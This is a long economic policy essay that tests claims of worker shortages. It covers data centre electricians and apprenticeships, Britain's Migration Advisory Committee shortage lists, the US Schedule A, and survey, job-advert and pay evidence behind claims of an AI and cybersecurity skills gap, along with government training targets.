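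Technology companies have tried to bypass the apprenticeship. Meta has committed $115 million to a program that offers four weeks of paid training and a guaranteed job on one of its construction sites. Google is putting $50 million into a fund to train more than 300,000 workers, which is less than $170 each and a small fraction of what Per Scholas spent. A four-week credential qualifies a worker for a narrow range of tasks and does not lead to a license. It can fill a gap on a site that will be finished in two years, and the guaranteed job is an advantage over TechHire, whose graduates often found that employers wanted experience. It is unclear whether Meta's trainees will earn more once the site closes.

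### The federal target of a million apprentices

The federal government wants a far larger expansion. In April 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to plan for a million apprentices a year across all occupations. In July its AI Action Plan directed the Labor Department to identify the jobs that AI infrastructure most needs and to expand apprenticeships in them. CSIS estimates that, in its high scenario, programs for the trades that build data centres would have to grow by at least half by 2030.

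Like PCAST's million extra graduates, the apprenticeship target of a million has no obvious connection to any estimate of demand for electricians or other workers. An apprenticeship target does have a safeguard that a degree target lacks, because employers have to hire each apprentice and will not take on many they cannot use. The safeguard weakens if subsidies pay employers to call ordinary jobs apprenticeships. If officials count people who are enrolled, an electrician on a five-year program appears in five annual totals, while a shop assistant on a one-year program appears in one. If they count new starts, short programs look better. Neither count measures how many people finish, and at Mathematica's completion rate a million starts would produce about 450,000 qualified workers.

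### When building slows

Demand for construction crews depends on how much is built each year, so it can fall even while the number of data centres keeps rising. Suppose companies add 10,000 megawatts one year, enough to employ 9,000 electricians by CSIS's coefficient. If they add only 6,000 the next year, the country has more data centres than ever but work for only 5,400 of those electricians, and the other 3,600 must find other jobs. Petroleum engineers were in the same position in 2015, when existing wells kept producing oil but companies cut back on drilling new ones.

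Finished data centres offer few jobs to replace those in construction. Stargate's agreement in Abilene requires it to keep only 57 people once construction ends, and broader estimates put the eventual staff at 357. Goldman Sachs expected data centres to be more than 95 percent full by late 2026 and demand for space to level off from 2027, with a risk of overcapacity later. But Meta planned to open its Hyperion project in phases through 2030, and CSIS's high scenario has investment running past that year. Forecasts of a peak have already been wrong at least once, and an apprentice who starts now cannot know whether AI construction will still be growing in 2031.

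Local opposition also makes it uncertain where electricians will be needed. Hsu reported that many communities are trying to block new data centres, which has put residents at odds with the union electricians who would build them. A developer turned away in one county may build in another, which would hardly change national demand for electricians. But apprentices who joined a local program because of a planned site may find that the work has moved several hours away.

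The risk is greatest in small places. GracePort estimated the number of future sites per 1,000 existing skilled trades workers in each area. Dallas had the most sites, 181, but it also had about 179,000 trades workers, so the ratio was only one per 1,000. Chambersburg, Pennsylvania, had 54 possible sites and about 2,620 trades workers, or more than 20 per 1,000. If most of those sites go ahead, Chambersburg will be severely short of electricians for a few years. If it trains enough local people to fill the gap, it will have far too many electricians afterwards.

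Nationally, electricians are much better protected than petroleum engineers were. Nearly every building needs wiring, and Oxford Economics forecasts that data centres will make up only 4.5 percent of American construction in 2030. About six weeks of the openings that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects in the trade each year would be enough to employ all 9,000 electricians in the earlier calculation. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory has also estimated that electric cars, heat pumps and electrified industry could raise electricity use in 2050 up to 38 percent above the standard forecast, and most of that increase would require electricians to install equipment. Petroleum engineers in 2015 had one industry to work for, much of it in Texas and Oklahoma, and it was cutting jobs everywhere at once.

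Some of the alternative work is less open to data centre electricians than it sounds. Goldman Sachs estimates that the United States will need 207,000 additional workers in electricity transmission by 2030, but building power lines is a separate trade, learned on different equipment. The median line worker earns $92,560. Wiring houses usually pays less than wiring data centres, so an electrician who bought a house based on two years' overtime could get into financial difficulty even while employed.

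Most states require electricians to pass a licensing test, and qualifying for it takes thousands of supervised hours. This slows the supply of new electricians during a boom, which raises pay for those already licensed. It also limits the chance of a flood of newcomers like the one petroleum engineering had in 2017. But requirements differ between states, so a license earned in Virginia may not be enough to start work in Texas when the Virginia sites are finished. CSIS recommends that states agree to recognize each other's licenses. This would cost very little compared with a new training center, and it would help employers fill jobs now and help electricians find work when local projects end.

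## Britain's official test of shortage claims

British ministers usually ask a standing panel of economists whether a shortage is real before they decide which jobs employers may fill from abroad. The panel, the Migration Advisory Committee, first met in December 2007, with the labor economist David Metcalf as chair, four other economists and two members from government bodies. It publishes its evidence and reasoning, but ministers can ignore its advice. Its original job was to draw up a shortage occupation list. Employers hiring for a listed job could recruit from outside Europe without advertising in Britain first, and the recruits were exempt from the usual earnings and qualification requirements.

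### Skilled, short and sensible

The method dates from the Migration Advisory Committee's *Skilled, Shortage, Sensible* (2008). The committee asked whether each job was skilled, whether there was a shortage of workers to do it, and whether immigration was a sensible response.

An occupation counted as skilled if it met two of three conditions: at least half of its workers had qualifications equal to two A levels (the exams British pupils take at 18), its median pay was at least £10 an hour, and official statisticians placed it in the top two of their four skill levels. Of 353 occupations, 192 qualified. The committee then used twelve indicators to look for shortages among them.

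| Type | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Employers' reports | Vacancies that employers blame on applicants' lack of skills, as a share of employment, of all vacancies and of hard-to-fill vacancies |
| Pay | Growth in median hourly pay; growth in mean hourly pay; the extra pay the occupation offers to people with A-level qualifications |
| Employment | Changes in the number of unemployed people seeking the work, in full-time hours, in total employment, and in the share of staff with less than a year in the job |
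| Vacancies | Change in how long adverts stay open; vacancies per unemployed person |

For seven of the indicators, the committee set the threshold at 1.5 times the value for the median occupation, a rule that Canadian officials had also used. This makes little sense when the median is close to zero, because then almost any difference from it looks like a shortage. For the other five, the committee flagged the top quarter of occupations. Twenty occupations passed at least half of the indicators that had usable data, which made them strong candidates.

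A high score was not enough to get an occupation onto the list. The committee also took evidence from more than 100 organizations, mostly employers and their representative bodies, and checked what they said against the indicators. If an occupation had a high score but nobody had made a case for it, the committee left it off and looked for evidence.

To judge whether immigration was sensible, the committee asked what else employers could do, such as raising pay, buying labor-saving equipment or moving the work abroad. It also asked whether visas would discourage training and how they would affect productivity and resident workers. Employers had a good case if they had trained people for years and still could not fill their posts, or if their trainees were partway through a long course. The committee was wary of industries that had trained hardly anyone.

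The resulting list covered jobs held by about 700,000 people, down from over a million on the government's previous list. By the early 2010s the committee wanted to cut that number to 190,000, according to *Revised Shortage Occupation List*, a law firm's note.

### Late data, arbitrary thresholds and public pay

Critics say the data arrive too late. The pay figures in the 2008 report covered the year to April 2007, and the committee published them in September 2008, when Britain was already in recession. The committee replied that employers' evidence was more up to date and that it would review part of the list within six months. That is a fair answer, but it means relying more on evidence from employers who want visas for their recruits.

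The committee conceded that there was no single right threshold. The choice matters because an occupation can pass several indicators by chance. On average, each indicator flagged about a quarter of occupations. If the indicators were unrelated, so that every occupation had a one in four chance of passing each one, a rough calculation gives about ten of the 192 occupations passing six or more of the twelve indicators by chance. Twelve occupations actually did. About eight would pass exactly six by chance, and eight did. Some of the indicators tend to move together, especially the three from the employer survey, which makes high scores by chance more common still.

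A score of six was therefore weak evidence of a shortage. A score of eight or more was much stronger evidence, because chance alone would produce fewer than one such occupation and there were four: moulders, photographers, musicians and welders. Engineering technicians scored six, and software professionals scored three.

Critics also object that hospitals, schools and care homes cannot raise wages freely, which weakens the wage test. In 2008 nurses and doctors each passed one of the twelve indicators, and primary teachers passed two. Only three indicators measure pay, so pay rules alone cannot explain such low scores. Some of the vacancy data were also poor for professional jobs because they came from state job centers, where employers seldom advertise such jobs.

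The committee accepted that public budgets may be fixed for a few years, but argued that pay should rise in the long run and that it would not be sensible to run important services on low-paid immigrant labor. Pay in the care sector did not rise enough to avoid this. Between 2022 and 2025, Britain gave an average of about 49,000 visas a year to care workers coming from abroad, more than twice as many as to all other mid-skilled workers combined. In July 2025 the government stopped issuing these visas.

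### The Temporary Shortage List

The list became less important after Britain left the European Union. Many jobs below graduate level then qualified for a work visa without being on it, and listing mainly meant lower fees and a lower minimum salary. The lower minimum was odd, because a shortage ought to push pay up. In 2023 the committee recommended abolishing the list, and in 2024 the government replaced it with a shorter Immigration Salary List.

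In July 2025 the government limited its main work visa to graduate jobs. Employers can now recruit for mid-skilled jobs from abroad only if the job is on a new Temporary Shortage List. An interim version expires on December 31, 2026, according to the law firm Bates Wells (2026). The committee's advice on what should replace it is in the Migration Advisory Committee's *Temporary Shortage List* (2026), published in July. An occupation must now pass four tests:

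1. It is short of workers, or soon will be.
2. The industries that rely on it have a credible plan, called a Jobs Plan, to use more British workers.
3. Somebody is managing the risk that employers will exploit migrants.
4. Visas are a suitable response to this kind of shortage.

Only occupations that matter to the government's industrial strategy or to infrastructure can apply.

| Stage | Occupations | Visas a year |
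|---|---|---|
| Potentially crucial to government priorities | 82 | 10,000 |
| Government department submitted a Jobs Plan | 46 | 8,000 |
| Recommended for the list | 28 | 4,000 |

Of the 18 occupations that had plans but did not get onto the list, seven failed the shortage test, seven had plans the committee did not believe in, and two were unsuitable. The committee wanted the most skilled dancers and musicians to use the graduate route instead. It recommended all 28 successful occupations for only 18 months, because none had a plan good enough for the full three years.

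The occupations that used the most visas did badly on the test. Marketing staff received about 1,000 visas a year, but job adverts per marketing employee had fallen by more than half since 2022. The committee pointed out that high visa use, which some plans presented as a sign of shortage, also depends on visa rules and on how employers recruit.

The committee has also moved away from fixed thresholds. It now looks at how pay, hours, the number of job adverts and how long they stay open have changed since 2019 relative to the national average. These indicators "rarely pointed conclusively to shortage." The committee therefore relied mainly on the plans, though it called their evidence generally weak, and gave borderline cases the benefit of the doubt. This avoids arbitrary thresholds but makes the test much easier to pass. Vacancies per unemployed person fell from 1.0 in 2022 to 0.4 in early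 2026, so one would expect fewer real shortages.

The committee did not treat AI's effects as decisive for any occupation, because the evidence on particular occupations was too limited. This matters little for welders but is more questionable for data analysts, whom the committee recommended on mixed evidence of shortage even though AI can already do much analytical work.

The Home Secretary had separately asked whether IT and engineering firms depended on foreign graduates. The Migration Advisory Committee's *Professionals in IT and engineering* (2025) found that they did not. Most new hires were already living in Britain, according to Vialto Partners' *Migration Advisory Committee review of the IT and Engineering sectors published*.

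### How engineering technicians passed

The case of engineering technicians shows how the test works. In *Migration Advisory Committee (MAC)* (2026), its response to the committee's call for evidence, the Royal Academy of Engineering claimed persistent shortages across a wide range of technical jobs, including this one. It cited an analysis by Skills England, a government agency, of occupations in demand. The National Engineering Policy Centre, which represents engineering bodies, cited a 2025 survey in which over three-quarters of employers struggled to recruit people with engineering and technology skills, up from half in 2021.

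Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. The Migration Advisory Committee noted that the Skills England analysis measures demand, not shortage. The survey covers all of engineering and technology, and the share of employers who reported trouble rose while the wider labor market loosened.

The committee's own data showed that technicians' pay had grown consistently but only marginally faster than the national average since 2019. The committee also found evidence that demand would grow. Two government departments had submitted plans, one for manufacturing and one for semiconductors and quantum technology, which the committee thought acceptable but "not overwhelmingly strong." It worried that employers might use the category for jobs that belong on the graduate route. It recommended 18 months on the list.

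The case for engineering technicians is weak by the wage test. Britain employs about 100,000 of them and grants about 363 visas a year for the occupation, or roughly one for every 275 workers. Accepting the case will therefore do little to relieve any shortage, and refusing it would probably have done the industry little harm.

The test was more useful for separating jobs that the academy had grouped together. Of the 26 occupations in the academy's claim that had a Jobs Plan, the committee accepted 19, one of them only for overhead line workers, and rejected seven. It rejected aircraft maintenance workers because their pay, hours and job adverts had all grown more slowly than the national average throughout the period. The occupation also had the smallest share of workers over 50 of any manufacturing occupation with a plan, so a wave of retirements was unlikely. The committee rejected laboratory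 technicians because the people who already qualify each year could fill almost all of the projected gap.

### Plans to train workers

An industry must therefore show a training plan to get onto the list, but it does not yet have to show that the plan works. Most plans described things that were already happening. The government had announced three packages worth more than £800 million for skills in construction, technology and engineering, but the committee found little detail on how many people the packages would train.

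The committee acknowledged that plans also have a free-rider problem. A firm that trains nobody can still hire from abroad if other firms' efforts make the industry's plan look good, while a firm that trains many people can lose access because a government department wrote a poor plan. Air conditioning and refrigeration installers passed the shortage test because forecast demand was large for such a small occupation, but they failed overall because the actions in their plan were vague. If the forecast is right, their employers will face a shortage without access to visas to fill it.

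Portes told Parliament in *Written evidence submitted by Professor Jonathan Portes* that there was much less evidence than the government implied that restricting migration increases training or wages. He asked for independent evidence on shortages and for realistic adjustment periods. If ministers accept the advice, visas will be available for eighteen months, from January 2027 to June 2028, which is too short a time to judge a training program. The committee proposes to look at revised plans in October 2027, when an apprentice who started a three-year course that January will have finished only a quarter of it. The committee has said that later reviews will look at progress, such as apprenticeship starts and wages, rather than promises.

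Some of these shortages do not look temporary. Six of the twenty occupations that passed at least half of their indicators in 2008 are among the 28 that the committee recommended in 2026: welders, pipe fitters, moulders, metal machinists, ship's officers and engineering technicians. Statisticians have redrawn some of the categories since then, and the two reports cannot show that the shortages were continuous. But eighteen years is long enough to train several cohorts of welders. Many plans blamed competition from other industries without explaining why employers could not offer better pay or conditions, or train more people.

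### The American list that rarely changes

The United States has no equivalent committee. Its closest thing to a shortage list is Schedule A, which the Labor Department keeps for employers who sponsor foreigners for permanent residence. These employers normally have to advertise the job and show that no qualified American is available at the prevailing wage. For occupations on Schedule A, the department has already decided that too few Americans are available, so employers can skip that step. The only occupations on the list are nursing and physical therapy, though it also covers people of exceptional ability in the sciences or arts. It has barely changed since 1991.

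In October 2023 President Biden ordered the department to ask the public whether to add AI and other STEM occupations to the list. It did so that December and also asked what data it could use to identify shortages. But it had not changed the list when he left office in January 2025.

Australia, by contrast, publishes a new list every year. In October 2026 its skills agency found a national shortage in 27 percent of the occupations it assessed, down from a record 36 percent in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Number of Australian occupations with workforce shortages declines* (2026). Cyber security engineers were on the 2025 list but not the 2026 one. An annual list can overreact to noisy data, but once an occupation is on a permanent list, the shortage claim is no longer tested. American hospitals can sponsor nurses through Schedule A whether or not better pay would fill their vacancies. If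 the Labor Department had added petroleum engineers to Schedule A during the boom of 2013 and left them there, oil companies could still have used the exemption in 2016, while laying off engineers.

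## Claims of an AI skills shortage and the policies built on them

Britain's Migration Advisory Committee examines shortage claims when employers want visas, but it has no say in ministers' decisions to train people. Since 2025, American, British and European authorities have promised large-scale AI training. The shortage claims behind these promises come from employer surveys, counts of job adverts, forecasts of how many workers need retraining, and reports of very high pay for AI researchers.

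### Employers who cannot find AI skills

In February 2026 the staffing company ManpowerGroup announced that AI skills had become the hardest in the world for employers to find. The announcement, *Global Talent Shortage Reaches Turning Point as AI Skills Claim Top Spot* (2026), draws on interviews with 39,063 employers in 41 countries in October 2025. Its main figure, that 72 percent had difficulty filling roles, covers jobs of every kind. Only 20 percent named AI model and application development as hard to find and 19 percent named AI literacy, compared with 19 percent for engineering and 18 percent for sales and marketing.

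The 72 percent figure does not show how many jobs were vacant or what they paid. A firm with one hard-to-fill vacancy counts the same as a firm with five hundred. Difficulty hiring was nearly as common among firms with fewer than ten employees (64 percent) as among those with 1,000 to 4,999 (75 percent), although a small firm may fill only one or two jobs a year. The answers probably measure how employers feel about hiring more than how many jobs they cannot fill.

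The figure also moves little when the labor market changes. According to HRD's *AI skills top list of hardest-to-find capabilities for employers worldwide* (2026), it rose from 40 percent in 2016 to a peak of 77 percent in 2023 and has fallen only five points since. Fortune (2025) noted that hiring was cooling when employers gave the latest answers. In Britain, vacancies per unemployed person have more than halved since 2022, yet 73 percent of employers reported difficulty.

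Only 19 percent of employers said they were raising wages in response, while 27 percent were training their existing staff. There may still have been a shortage, since employers usually try cheaper remedies first, but most had not tried raising wages, which would show whether there was one. ManpowerGroup also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it makes its money finding workers for firms that cannot find them on their own. The American advocacy group BPC Action nevertheless uses the survey's US figure, nearly 70 percent, to argue for new approaches to education in an age of AI.

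### Job adverts that mention AI

A second kind of claim relies on what employers write in job adverts. The consulting firm PwC analyzed more than a billion adverts from 27 countries for its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026). It found that adverts for "AI specialist jobs" rose by 68.9 percent between 2024 and 2025, while all adverts rose by 8.6 percent.

PwC counts a job as an AI specialist job if the advert asks for at least one AI skill on a list kept by the data company Lightcast. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2025) uses a list of 279 skills from the same company. An advert for a marketing manager who can write chatbot prompts could therefore qualify. More than 60 percent of the companies Payscale surveyed had updated their job listings to ask for AI skills, according to CBS News' *AI skills are in demand, but don't always command a pay premium*. If a firm advertises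 100 jobs a year and asks for AI skills in two of them one year and four the next, its count of AI specialist jobs doubles, even though it is hiring the same number of people.

Some of the growth in adverts asking for AI skills must reflect real demand. In a sample of ten million American job adverts, Castaneda and colleagues found that the share asking for AI skills rose from between 1 and 1.5 percent before late 2022 to nearly 3.5 percent at the end of 2025. But demand for a skill can grow while a firm's total hiring shrinks. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, describes a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which firms exposed to AI hired more people for AI work between 2010 and 2018 but fewer people overall. An increase can also be a recovery from an earlier fall. In Britain, PwC reported a 61 percent rise in AI adverts, which brought them back to about the level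 of 2022.

### How large the pay premium is

Pay is the stronger evidence of a shortage. PwC put the average premium for AI skills at 62 percent and illustrated it with two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills. Its method compares the average salary in a sector's job adverts that mention AI skills with the average in those that do not. It does not adjust for education, experience or location, so it is not a comparison of two such lawyers.

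Suppose a bank advertises 60 branch jobs at $50,000 and 40 engineering jobs at $100,000, and 10 of the engineering adverts mention AI. The AI adverts offer $100,000 on average and the rest offer $66,667. Comparing these averages gives a 50 percent premium for AI skills, even though engineers earn the same whether or not their advert mentions AI.

PwC's British figures show how unstable such averages are. The wage premium for AI skills tripled in a year, from 11 to 34.2 percent, but PwC UK's *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026) announced that wages themselves had tripled. If other jobs paid £40,000 throughout, pay for the AI jobs rose from £44,400 to about £53,700, or 21 percent. That is still a very large increase for one year, and a change in the kinds of jobs that mention AI seems a likelier explanation than a sudden scarcity.

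Researchers who compare more similar jobs find smaller wage premiums. Castaneda and colleagues found a premium of almost 30 percent by the end of 2025 after adjusting for industry, state, education and experience, but not for occupation or employer. Researchers at Oxford found a premium of 23 percent in British adverts. One of them attributed it to a "global skills shortage" in the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026). *New Skills, Higher Pay* (Koll, Li and Tavares, 2026) used 53 million American adverts to compare jobs in the same occupation, industry, firm and county. It studied skills that were rare in adverts in 2010 and 2011 and common later, including AI skills.

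| Source | Which jobs it compares | Premium (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| PwC, 27 countries | Same sector | 62 |
| Castaneda and colleagues, US | Same industry, state, education and experience | nearly 30 |
| Study cited by Castaneda and colleagues, UK | AI and cybersecurity skills, alongside a comparison within the same role | about 9 |
| Koll and colleagues, US | Same occupation, industry, firm and county; all new skills | 2 to 4 |

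Most of the 62 percent therefore seems to arise because employers who mention AI offer jobs that are also better in other ways. But the lowest estimate may understate scarcity. If firms are short of machine learning engineers, they will raise pay for the whole occupation, and comparing two adverts for machine learning engineers will not detect the increase. Arrow's model of linked occupations has the same implication.

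The change in the American premium over time is better evidence of a shortage than its level. Before late 2022 the premium was about 15 to 20 percent. An increase to nearly 30 percent in three years means that pay in AI adverts grew roughly 3 percent a year faster than in similar adverts. Under the wage test, a shortage would produce this pattern, and it is the best evidence for one in this field. But the evidence is weakened because only about 36 percent of the adverts gave a salary, and the kinds of jobs that mention AI changed a great deal over those years.

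### Forecasts of how many people need retraining

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report*, published in January 2025, forecast that 59 of every 100 workers in the world would need training by 2030. The forecast came from a survey of just over 1,000 large employers, which together employed about 14 million people, less than half of one percent of the world's workers. The employers expected to train 29 of the 59 in their present jobs and move another 19 to other jobs in the same organization. The remaining 11 were unlikely to get the training.

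Most of the 59 already work for the employer who says they need training, so their need for training does not mean a job is vacant. The forecast also includes training of any length, from a two-hour session on new software to a two-year course.

Earlier editions gave similar shares: 54 percent by 2022 in the 2018 report, 50 percent by 2025 in 2020, and about 60 percent by 2027 in 2023. The Forum gets much the same answer whatever the economic conditions, as did the Information Technology Association of America, whose surveys found in both boom and bust that about half of all new computing jobs would go unfilled. Employers may expect that about half of their staff will always need to learn something.

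BPC Action cites a different forecast, from the McKinsey Global Institute, that more than 10 percent of the required skills will change in a third of jobs by 2030. This implies that at least 90 percent of the skills will stay the same in the other two-thirds.

### What researchers' pay can prove

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on his brother's podcast that Meta, a rival, had been offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer told employees that only a few senior people had received comparable offers, and that these were packages with several parts. But Meta was offering some researchers very large sums. Weeks later the *New York Times* reported that a 24-year-old researcher had accepted about $250 million from the company over four years.

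People who can lead the development of the most advanced AI systems are scarce by any wage test. There are perhaps a few thousand of them, and much of what they know comes from working on very large training runs, which only a handful of companies can afford. A government that wanted more of them could fund doctoral students, give universities more computing power or make visas easier to get, but online courses in using chatbots would not increase their number.

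AI researchers' pay does not show that workers in general are short of AI skills. If 5,000 researchers each got a raise of $2 million, the total would be $10 billion, or about $60 for each American worker. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) describes a study in which the pay advantage of American college graduates over less educated workers shrank after 2022, from about 87 percent to about 78 percent (0.626 to 0.575 in log points). Wage growth slowed most in occupations with high AI exposure. People in those occupations who use AI well may still be doing better than their colleagues, but a general shortage of the skills that go with AI would be hard to reconcile with falling relative pay in the jobs where AI is most useful.

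Castaneda and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that about 1 percent of workers have specialized AI skills. The OECD also considers the lack of skills an important limit on firms' use of AI. Together, these claims support training a modest number of specialists rather than a third of a country's workforce.

### The cybersecurity workforce gap

Campaigners have cited a shortage of millions of cybersecurity workers for years. Their usual source is ISC2, a membership body that sells professional certificates in the field. In 2024 it put the global gap at 4,763,963 people, 19.1 percent more than the year before, according to Government Technology. Ross (2025), in *Information Security Matters*, listed four figures then circulating, from 2.8 million to 4.8 million, and concluded that nobody knew the exact number.

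ISC2 calculated its workforce gap by asking security staff how many people their organizations would need to be properly secure, then subtracting an estimate of how many already worked in the field. If a hospital has eight security staff, their manager thinks it needs fourteen, and the finance director has approved one new post, the hospital adds six people to the gap but only one vacancy to the labor market. Arrow and Capron would have called the other five positions a shortage of demand.

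The size of ISC2's estimated workforce gap should have made readers suspicious. Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* put the existing workforce at 5.5 million, so the gap amounted to nearly nine missing workers for every ten employed. The Information Technology Association of America's 1998 claim, which implied one vacancy for every five computer workers, was already implausible. Yet people often described ISC2's gap as a count of unfilled positions.

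Employers acted as if they needed far fewer workers. The security workforce in North America shrank by 2.7 percent in the year when the global gap grew by 19 percent. In 2024, 37 percent of the organizations in ISC2's survey had cut security budgets and about a quarter had laid off security staff. The following year, a third said they lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately. Asked why they lacked skills, 30 percent of respondents said they could not find the right people, 29 percent said they did not have the budget to hire enough, and 10 percent said they could find the right people but not afford them. Some employers clearly have trouble finding specialists, but ISC2's method counted them together with employers who had decided not to hire.

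ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), a study of 16,029 practitioners and managers, was the first edition without an estimate of the headcount shortage, as MeriTalk noted. ISC2 explained that respondents now considered missing skills more important than missing people. Fifty-nine percent reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44 percent in 2024. ISC2's claim is now about a skills gap rather than headcount, which makes it harder to check against vacancies.

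Pay data give some support to a narrow version of the new claim. A fifth of respondents had received raises of more than 10 percent in the past year, but another fifth had received none. That spread would fit a shortage in a few specialties within an ordinary market, though it is less clear which specialties. AI was the skill that teams most often lacked, at 41 percent, but the five qualities hiring managers ranked highest were all general ones, led by problem solving and collaboration.

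AI has also begun to do some security work. In the summer of 2025, 28 percent of respondents said their teams had built AI tools into their operations, and another 19 percent were testing them. The tools monitor network traffic, flag unusual activity and sort the alerts that junior analysts used to review by hand. Of the teams using them, 63 percent reported a significant boost to productivity. Those figures are already out of date, because AI systems have since become far better at finding and exploiting software flaws. AI both raises and lowers demand for security workers. Defenders have more flaws to repair and face more capable attackers, but they need fewer people to monitor networks. Forecasting how many security workers countries will need in 2030 would require guessing which effect will be larger, and the job prospects of a beginner who trains as a monitoring analyst depend on the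 same question.

### What governments have promised and how they count

| Policy | Claim it rests on | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan and Labor Department guidance, 2025 | AI will change work in every industry | Jobs and earnings, for courses that use federal training money |
| US Pell grants for short courses, from July 2026 | A state's governor judges that the jobs are well paid, skilled or in demand | Completion, job placement, and earnings set against tuition |
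| UK AI Skills Boost, 2025 and 2026 | Lack of skills is holding back AI's benefits to the economy | Workers trained |
| EU skills strategy and targets for 2030 | Most small firms struggle to find skilled workers | People with basic digital skills, and technology specialists in work |

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 justifies training by the scale of the changes expected from AI, rather than by an estimate of missing workers. It told federal agencies to give AI skills priority in their education and training funds. The next month, the Labor Department encouraged states to spend money from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main US law that funds training for adults and laid-off workers, on AI literacy. States must report how many WIOA participants have jobs six months and a year after they leave, and what they earn. These outcomes are a better measure than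 attendance, but without a control group they cannot show whether the AI course made any difference.

Pell grants, the main federal grants for low-income college students, used to cover only programs of at least 15 weeks. Since July 2026 they can also pay for courses of 8 to 14 weeks. Congress set stricter conditions on these courses than on most training. At least 70 percent of students must finish, at least 70 percent of those must find jobs, and the price cannot exceed graduates' median earnings minus 150 percent of the poverty line.

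The completion rule would have shut out most of the TechHire programs, while Per Scholas would have passed it. The earnings rule is weaker because it compares graduates' earnings with the poverty line, not with what they would have earned anyway. For a single person in 2025, 150 percent of the poverty line was about $23,500. People in the TechHire control group who had jobs averaged roughly $27,500 a year without the program. A course that recruited similar people and taught them nothing useful could still charge about $4,000, the difference between the two figures. Governors also decide which occupations are in demand, and if they rely on projected openings, they will count every retirement as a need for training.

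Britain has made the largest promise relative to its size. In June 2025 the government said that it and its industry partners would train 7.5 million workers in AI by 2030, and in January 2026 it raised the target to 10 million, according to its *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026). Ten million is nearly a third of the workforce. The partners include Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, all of which sell AI products.

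The economic case rests on an estimate whose meaning changed as people repeated it. A UK government press release estimated that AI adoption could add up to £400 billion to the economy by 2030. In *AI Skills Boost*, Smith (2026), the head of Skills England, wrote that a lack of digital and AI skills was holding the country back from this gain. Adobe (2026), which has joined the program, then claimed that "closing that gap could add £400 billion," referring to the 18 percent of workers who lack essential digital skills. None of these sources had estimated how much of the gain depends on training.

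The government had better evidence that many people don't use AI. *Free AI training for all*, the UK government's announcement of the larger target, cites research in which only 21 percent of workers felt confident using AI at work and one in six businesses used it in mid-2025. Low use could mean that people lack the skills, but it could also mean that five in six firms had not yet found a use for AI, in which case few of them would have been short of people with AI skills.

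UKRI, the public body that funds research and innovation, justified a new AI Skills Hub by citing government and industry surveys that found a skills gap. *Innovate UK partners with PwC to launch new AI Skills Hub* reports that in PwC's research for UKRI, more than 73 percent of employers in four industries said they had shortages of AI-related skills. PwC won the contract to build the hub, worth £4 million according to BidStats' *UKRI-3797 AI Skills Hub* (2025), and became delivery partner for the wider program. It also publishes the 62 percent pay premium figure. These ties don't make PwC's findings wrong, but a government that wants independent evidence of a skills gap should not rely on the firm it pays to close that gap.

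The program counts people and courses, and some of the courses take less than 20 minutes and end with a virtual badge. Patel (2026) reports in *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’* that the partners had delivered a million courses by January 2026, but that officials would not break that number down by partner or course, citing commercial sensitivity. Patel also found that users had to pay for about 60 percent of the roughly 590 courses listed on the hub, although most from Microsoft, Google and Amazon were free.

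Britain tried something similar during the pandemic. The Department for Education's "skills toolkit" directed people to free online courses, and the published figures counted web hits as registrations and sometimes counted three minutes on a page as a completed course. The department stopped publishing them after the statistics regulator raised concerns. A much smaller part of the new plans does have a jobs target. It is a £27 million scheme that aims to help employers fill or create up to 1,000 technology jobs. Even at 1,000 jobs, the scheme would cost £27,000 a job, though the money also pays for new courses and traineeships.

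When the European Commission launched its Union of Skills strategy in March 2025, it cited a survey finding that nearly four in five small and medium-sized firms had trouble finding workers with the right skills. Like ManpowerGroup's survey, this one covered all kinds of skills, from welding to accounting. A month later the Commission promised an AI Skills Academy. The EU's existing targets for 2030 are for 80 percent of adults to have basic digital skills and for 20 million people to be employed as technology specialists. The specialist target is better than Britain's in that it counts only people who have found work, but neither target measures pay.

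The Commission had already opened a Cybersecurity Skills Academy in 2023, based on an estimated EU shortage of 260,000 to 500,000 people. A third of organizations reported a freeze on hiring security staff in 2024, according to ISC2 (2025), a set of slides on the EU available on a Commission-backed skills website.

### The case for acting now

Evidence of a shortage arrives late, and researchers need several more years to learn whether a course raised earnings. A government that waited for both would be training people for the job market of five years earlier. *We Can’t Build an AI Economy Without an AI-Ready Workforce*, by the National Skills Coalition, an American group that campaigns for training, argues that delay hurts poorer workers most because they have smaller savings to live on while they retrain and get less training from their employers.

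Basic AI training can also be justified without a shortage. Someone who learns to draft letters or check a spreadsheet with AI may do their present job better, and employers spend too little on general skills because staff can take them elsewhere. Small businesses are the most likely to need help. The Federation of Small Businesses, quoted in the British government's announcement, said that 46 percent of small firms lacked the skills or knowledge to use AI well. Little money would be wasted if the training proved unnecessary, since the £4 million contract for the hub comes to 40 pence for each of the 10 million workers. If a 20-minute course saves a worker one hour over the next year, the benefit exceeds the cost.

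This is a good argument for short, free, general courses. It gets weaker as the training gets longer and more specialized, since someone who gives up four months' wages to become a junior security analyst loses much more if the jobs are not there. Kornbluh and Rodney (2026), in *Milken-Harris Poll*, report that 80 percent of Americans want AI workforce programs now, but that shows only that the programs would be popular.

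### The case that training addresses the wrong problem

One objection is that employers already have enough capable applicants but cannot identify them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that firms use college degrees as an expensive substitute for evidence of competence, and that no single firm can justify the cost of building a good test. It proposes shared assessments, graded with AI, in which candidates do samples of the work. Its article also repeats shortage claims about construction and other growing fields without testing them, but its argument about hiring does not depend on those claims.

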